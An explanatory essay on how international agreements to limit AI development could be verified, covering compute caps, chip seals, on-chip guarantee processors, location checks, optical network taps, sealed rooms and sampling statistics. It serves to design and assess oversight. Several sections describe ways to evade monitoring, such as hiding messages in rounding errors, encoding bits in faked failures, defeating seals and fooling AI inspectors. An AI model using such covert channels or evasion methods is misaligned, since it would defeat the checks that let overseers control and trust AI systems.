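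Auditors need an AI researcher to spot work that has been put in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, but admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. For example, training a model to follow instructions more exactly could both prevent accidents and improve the product. A strict auditor would count this as capabilities work, so the cap would discourage some useful safety research.

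An auditor would randomly select about 30 of the projects the company had put outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The company would then describe them so that outsiders could test the classification. If mislabelled projects use a tenth of the compute outside the capabilities category, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one. If readers recognise only half of such projects from their descriptions, the chance that they find one falls to 79%, still high enough to worry a company that expects a penalty. Dean and Larsen want companies to report through channels where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California law requires, followed by financial reports. Executives who could face a penalty would have a reason to check their own staff.

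Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of the classification problem by counting compute towards the 25% for safety research only if the company published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would enforce publication without deciding whether the work was really about safety. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors. The publication rule is easier to check but cruder. Companies could seldom count safety work that they had good reason to keep secret, and any capabilities research they published could speed up everybody else.

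### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, relies on blunter limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
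- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000.

The training ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which European law imposes extra duties. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the limit, so the ban would rule out new training on that scale. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because methods keep improving.

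The 16-chip rule is the easiest to check. An inspector who finds 17 such chips in an undeclared building has found a violation, whatever the chips were doing, just as one banned missile was enough to violate the INF Treaty. At the speed assumed earlier for the Llama-sized training run, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so people with small, unmonitored clusters could hardly break the main ban. But they could pass 10²² operations, the point at which a run needs approval, in about 18 days without anybody noticing.

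Inside monitored sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and would check whether the chips were being used to train new models or run existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might allow more uses with fewer visits.

Even this agreement includes a rule that is hard to check, a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues propose the ban because researchers could go on finding better methods with small amounts of compute. They would enforce it through measures such as interviews and whistleblowers, but a researcher working out a new idea in a notebook leaves little for an inspector to find. The overseer could have a high q for the limits on chips and a much lower one for the limits on research. If better methods made 10²⁴ operations enough for a dangerous model, inspectors could correctly report that everybody was obeying the chip rules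 while the danger grew.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. A reader who puts the risk much lower, or who thinks developers can reduce it without stopping, should find the limits too blunt.

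### Doubts about any deal

Amodei belongs to the second group. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes companies can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not get there first. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later restart from a worse position, but expects governments to try some form of pacing soon. Leicht worries they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* expresses uncertainty about how far automated research will speed up AI or increase the danger. It still supports preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such bans would be easy to check but would not stop companies from training models in existing data centres.

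Some people want restraint but doubt that rival countries will agree to it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation and more so about international limits, though it notes that the narrow supply of chips gives governments a lot of leverage. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a country gains nothing by slowing down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models to learn from and less to steal.

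AI Frontiers argues that the obstacle is political and that governments would accept inspectors once they were frightened enough. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing. But fear of a rival can also make a government less willing to open its laboratories, and the governments that most want to inspect each other may be the least willing to share their files.

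## Monitoring devices in AI data centres

Governments that refuse whole-lab inspection might still accept devices that check how a company uses its chips without revealing its files. The simplest are seals and meters that an inspector could learn to use in an afternoon. The most ambitious devices use cryptography to prove facts about a calculation while keeping its data secret, but very few people could tell whether these devices work.

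Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks that states could combine. Three are technical: security functions built into AI chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. These three could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of research problems.

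The table starts with the devices that are easiest to check. It adds seals and zero-knowledge proofs to the three technical layers.

| Device | What it can show | What people must trust | Who can check it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and chip counts | The declared chips are present and nobody has opened their cases | The seal and the earlier photographs | Anybody with a camera and a list | Inspectors in other fields have long used them |
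| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | The meter and its wiring | An electrician, plus a specialist to interpret the readings | Ready for rough checks |
| Network taps | Which data went in and out | The tap, and the absence of any other route | Network engineers | Ordinary taps are common, but treaty versions are untested |
| Functions built into chips | What a chip calculated, or where it is | The chip's design, factory and secret keys | Chip designers, and only in part | Some security functions are on sale, but compute meters are years away |
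| Zero-knowledge proofs | A stated calculation gave a stated result | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | Cryptographers | They work slowly on fairly small models |

An inspector can seal a server by painting glitter nail varnish over its screws and photographing the result. The flakes settle at random, so anybody who opens the case and repaints the screws will leave a different pattern. A visitor with no training can compare a later photograph with the first and check the chips' serial numbers against a list, but will learn nothing about what the chips are calculating. A capable state might also defeat the seal, so Cankaya would use seals only alongside guards, cameras and random inspections.

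Power meters reveal a little more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and lists rough power monitoring among those overseers could use now. But a climate simulation, like AI training, can draw a lot of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake one for the other. Software that combines power with other measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. At that rate, 10,000 jobs that aren't AI training could produce about 500 false alarms, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

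Cankaya argues that even accurate totals, such as the compute used in a training run or the share spent on customers, would reveal too little. Suppose an agreement allows a company to run an approved model for customers but forbids using it for fraud or covert propaganda. Permitted and forbidden uses could draw the same power and fall under the same heading in the accounts. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every calculation. This seems right for rules about how people use a model. Enforcing a rule that only caps compute requires less detail, though auditors may still have to examine individual jobs to check the company's totals.

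### Chips that nobody can inspect

Two rival states could not rely on measurements made inside the chip that performs a calculation, although that is the obvious place to make them. Each state would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the chip, and nobody can examine a finished chip thoroughly enough to rule that out.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and leading chips have dozens of layers. A laboratory could in principle map a whole chip by photographing the top layer with a scanning microscope, stripping it off and repeating the process for each layer below. No known method does this without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so the map might not describe other chips from the same production line.

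Destroying a random sample is still useful against some kinds of cheating. If an attack works only when 5% of the chips contain a hidden circuit, inspectors who take apart 59 chips have a 95% chance of finding one. But if a single altered chip among 100,000 is enough to leak secrets, the chance that the same sample includes it is only about 1 in 1,700. The microscope may also miss the alteration. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged chips during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout.

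The two states could watch the factory together instead, but the manufacturer would have to show a rival some of its most valuable trade secrets. They could also agree to use chips simple enough to inspect, as the Princeton researchers did when they built a warhead detector around the 6502. Microscopes can reliably image single-layer chips with large features. But chips have become faster largely because manufacturers have packed in more and smaller parts, so an inspectable chip will probably perform worse. The 6502 was fast enough to count gamma rays, but in an Apple IIe it runs at about a million cycles per second, while a single fast network cable can deliver more than 12 billion bytes per second.

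### The case for checks built into chips

Supporters of on-chip checks think the benefits justify years of research. Baker and colleagues write that such checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they measure the calculation where it happens. Chips in any location could also do much of the checking automatically, which would reduce the need for inspectors.

The best-known proposal, by James Petrie and colleagues, is for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, and everything going into or out of the chip would pass through it. The processor could count operations and record hashes of the training data. By accounting for all of the chip's work, it could also show that the operator had not done a forbidden kind of training. If somebody opened the case, the processor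 would wipe its secrets and could blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

This arrangement is attractive to distrustful states because they would need to trust only the guarantee processor and its case, however complex the AI chip is. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs so that outsiders can study the processor's logic. They are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but accept that early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules. Strong physical security could take several years to achieve.

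Open designs help overseers check how a monitoring device is designed, but whether that design is what gets installed still depends on the factory. Engineers also don't know how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

Another of Petrie's designs spreads the checks across the AI chip. About 10,000 small circuits would each control some essential part of the chip and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of them, but they would have no protective case around them.

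Nvidia already sells chips with some of the necessary parts. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an operator could reach them through the chip's basic software. The H100 also has a secure mode that can confirm to an outsider which software is running. This mode did not extend across the many chips used together in a large training run, though Nvidia has advertised that ability for later models. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors.

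Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. One estimate is that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. Governments may also object to a device that lets a foreign power switch off their computers. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, which would reduce the risk of any one of them abusing the device.

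### American law and the location of chips

Checking where a chip is requires much less new technology. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A late reply proves little, because the network may be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The method fails if somebody copies the key out of the chip.

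American lawmakers want to use location checks to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). A text submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August would have required exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism, which could be location signals or periodic visits by auditors. Rehman objects that the visits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to bring the chips back before the auditors arrive.

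CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill does not require kill switches and postpones more intrusive controls until after a feasibility study. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, still called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already work on H100 chips.

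Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm this. Legislators could test the claim by placing some chips in locations known only to them and checking whether the software locates them correctly.

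In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence act. Foster planned to propose a stricter law in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The current bill would help the government find smuggled chips but not determine what those chips were calculating.

### Taps that need no shared chip

Two designs from 2026 do not require a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that records all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Cankaya's working paper includes such devices in a larger system for checking what the data were.

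Both rely on *passive optical splitters*. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light in one passes into the other. Each side then receives a copy of the signal. A splitter contains no electronics, so an inspector with a microscope can look for tampering.

The recording works like this:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that a group of AI chips can communicate with the outside only through the gateway.
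2. The gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no code. Some fields need random numbers. Each side's device commits to a number, both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines them so that neither side can choose the result.
3. The verifier's tap calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends out only those hashes. Ideally its circuits can do nothing else and run no software that somebody could hack.
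4. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the tap's output. The operator calculates the same hashes independently and would notice if the tap sent anything more.
5. The hashes pass through the operator's own equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes any message the tap has hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator has not changed the hashes.

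The verifier now has a long list of hashes, and the operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, in case the verifier asks about it.

Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes down a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
2. The operator puts the matching data into the room, along with a record of which model produced them and how. If the data are missing or give a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
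3. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the AI calculation and compares the result with the recorded one.
4. The computers also check the work against the agreement's rules, such as whether the company used an approved model.
5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If they find no problem, it may consist of nothing more than the hashes they checked.

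Repeating an AI calculation in a reasonable time requires a fast chip, which nobody can inspect. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small, simple device keep the recorded answer and give the fast chip only the inputs. A compromised chip could return a wrong answer, but it would have no access to the recorded answer it needed to match.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier can learn a lot from a small sample, as officials can from 59 ballots in an election audit. Suppose a share p of the traffic breaks the rules, and every check of forbidden traffic exposes it. By the same reasoning as for the ballots, n independent random checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that would still have a 5% chance of escaping, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

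(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. After 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%.

As with ballots, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 300 checks still give the same 1% limit. But 1% of 17 billion is 170 million requests. If a company could do serious harm with 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the verifier would need about 51 million checks a day to rule them out with the same confidence. Sampling works much better against a company that runs an unapproved model on a large scale than against one that occasionally misuses an approved model.

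The rule also assumes perfect checks. If the computers in the sealed room recognise only half the violations they examine, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 2% after 300 checks. An unapproved model is fairly easy to recognise because its file has the wrong hash, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud requires judgement. Cankaya suggests giving that job to AI inspectors, which someone cheating might learn to fool.

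### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a sealed room

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room if they become efficient enough to compute. The operator would use the private data to produce a mathematical proof that the stated model gave the stated answer. The verifier could check the proof without its own equipment accessing the data.

Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and three could complete 300 checks a day. Cankaya extrapolates from smaller models that a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much chip time per proof. The same 300 checks would then require about 28 chips, a tiny part of a 200,000-chip fleet.

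The verifier needs only a sample, so the computation required may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. But nobody has demonstrated the method on a model that large. The standard systems hide a model's parameters but reveal its architecture, which a company may also want to keep secret. They also use whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so the two calculations may give slightly different answers.

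### Messages hidden in rounding errors

Slightly different answers are a problem in the sealed room too. A chip rounds each result as it adds numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the model's next word. If the verifier ignores small differences, the operator can hide a message in them.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. A fleet of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. This is a worst-case estimate, which assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls all the outputs.

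The remedy is to repeat the calculation exactly. Cankaya thinks the operator can make this possible by recording the type of chip, the software, how the work was divided and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a four-billion-parameter model this way. Supporting large models and many kinds of chip would take more engineering, and a slow simulation would limit the number of checks.

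An operator could also send messages by faking breakdowns. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's Llama 3 training records that 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day. The point at which a reply breaks off can encode about 13 bits, so faking failures at that rate could send a little over 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow to leak a model, but a 2,000-character note describing a better training method would take about two weeks.

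### Malfunction or cheating

A mismatch may come from a lie or a faulty chip, so the verifier first repeats the calculation to help locate the problem. If a computer in the sealed room made the error, the new result will probably match the operator's. If the error happened in the operator's original run, the mismatch will remain, and the cause could still be a fault or a lie.

Counting mismatches over time gives better evidence. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks a day, and earlier tests have shown that faults in an honest operator's equipment cause an average of one mismatch a day. An operator who breaks the rules in 0.1% of the traffic will add about ten a day, far more than faults would plausibly cause. An operator who breaks them in 0.01% will add only about one. Faults alone cause two or more mismatches on about a quarter of days, so inspectors couldn't identify this second operator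 from one day's figures. But after a month they would have about 60 mismatches where they expected 30, and faults alone would be very unlikely to cause that many.

This only works if the expected number of mismatches is accurate. An operator who plans to cheat could inflate that number by making the equipment seem unreliable during the trial period, so the verifier should also test identical equipment elsewhere. A steady excess of mismatches might come from a bad batch of chips, which the inspectors would have to rule out before accusing anybody of cheating.

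Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of investigations that reveal more data at each step and end in a finding of either error or intent. The working paper does not specify the steps, partly because the question is political. To protect the operator, the agreement would also have to limit how often the verifier's computer in the sealed room may fail before the operator can demand an investigation, because that computer could leak one bit of a secret each time it deliberately disagreed with the others.

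### Training runs are harder to monitor

Chips that serve customers can work in groups of a few hundred. The traffic crossing each group's boundary is mostly questions, answers and files, which a tap can record in full. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange the numbers they are adjusting, so inspectors must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its internal cables, which carry far more data. Cankaya suggests recording random samples from these cables. Engineers still have to establish whether the fastest cables would keep working if a splitter diverted some of their light.

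A tap at the outer boundary would also not stop a secret training run, though it would make it hard to get the resulting model out of the building. The operator might leave the model there and extract only its most useful ideas, and the faked breakdowns could be enough for that.

Inspectors could look for the secret run by checking for spare memory. They would fill a machine's memory with random data, then request unpredictable pieces of it. If the operator has overwritten some of the data to make room for a hidden model, the machine must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes at least roughly ten times as long. Filling the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes and interrupts the chips' normal work. Nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can time the replies precisely enough to tell one server's memory from another's.

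### What each side still has to trust

In Cankaya's system, both sides need to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. Neither has to prove that the other's processors contain no hidden circuits, because each can compare the output of those processors with the output of its own. This leaves much less hardware to trust than an AI chip would, and two countries with good engineers might both accept it.

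A legislator could understand the splitter, compare two hashes and work out 3/n on a calculator, but could not judge whether the gateway removes every hidden message, whether the three computers share a weakness, or whether signals escape as radio waves or sound, or through the power cables. Each government would therefore depend on its own specialists, which is at least better than depending on a rival's. Cankaya thinks inspectors could keep signal leaks from the AI chips below a few thousand bits a second, but does not expect them to reach zero. The sealed room needs stricter protection because it holds the company's secrets alongside a computer that the verifier controls.

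Cankaya and colleagues have also not built the gateway, only simulated its software. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while one fast data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that keep up with such links, so making the gateway fast enough may be easier than making it resist a state that has rehearsed its attack. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

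These devices cannot monitor a building that nobody has declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect finding such buildings to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail, as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but a search limited to large sites found the buildings housing only 15% of the total. At a declared site, inspectors who lose confidence in the devices can still cut the power.
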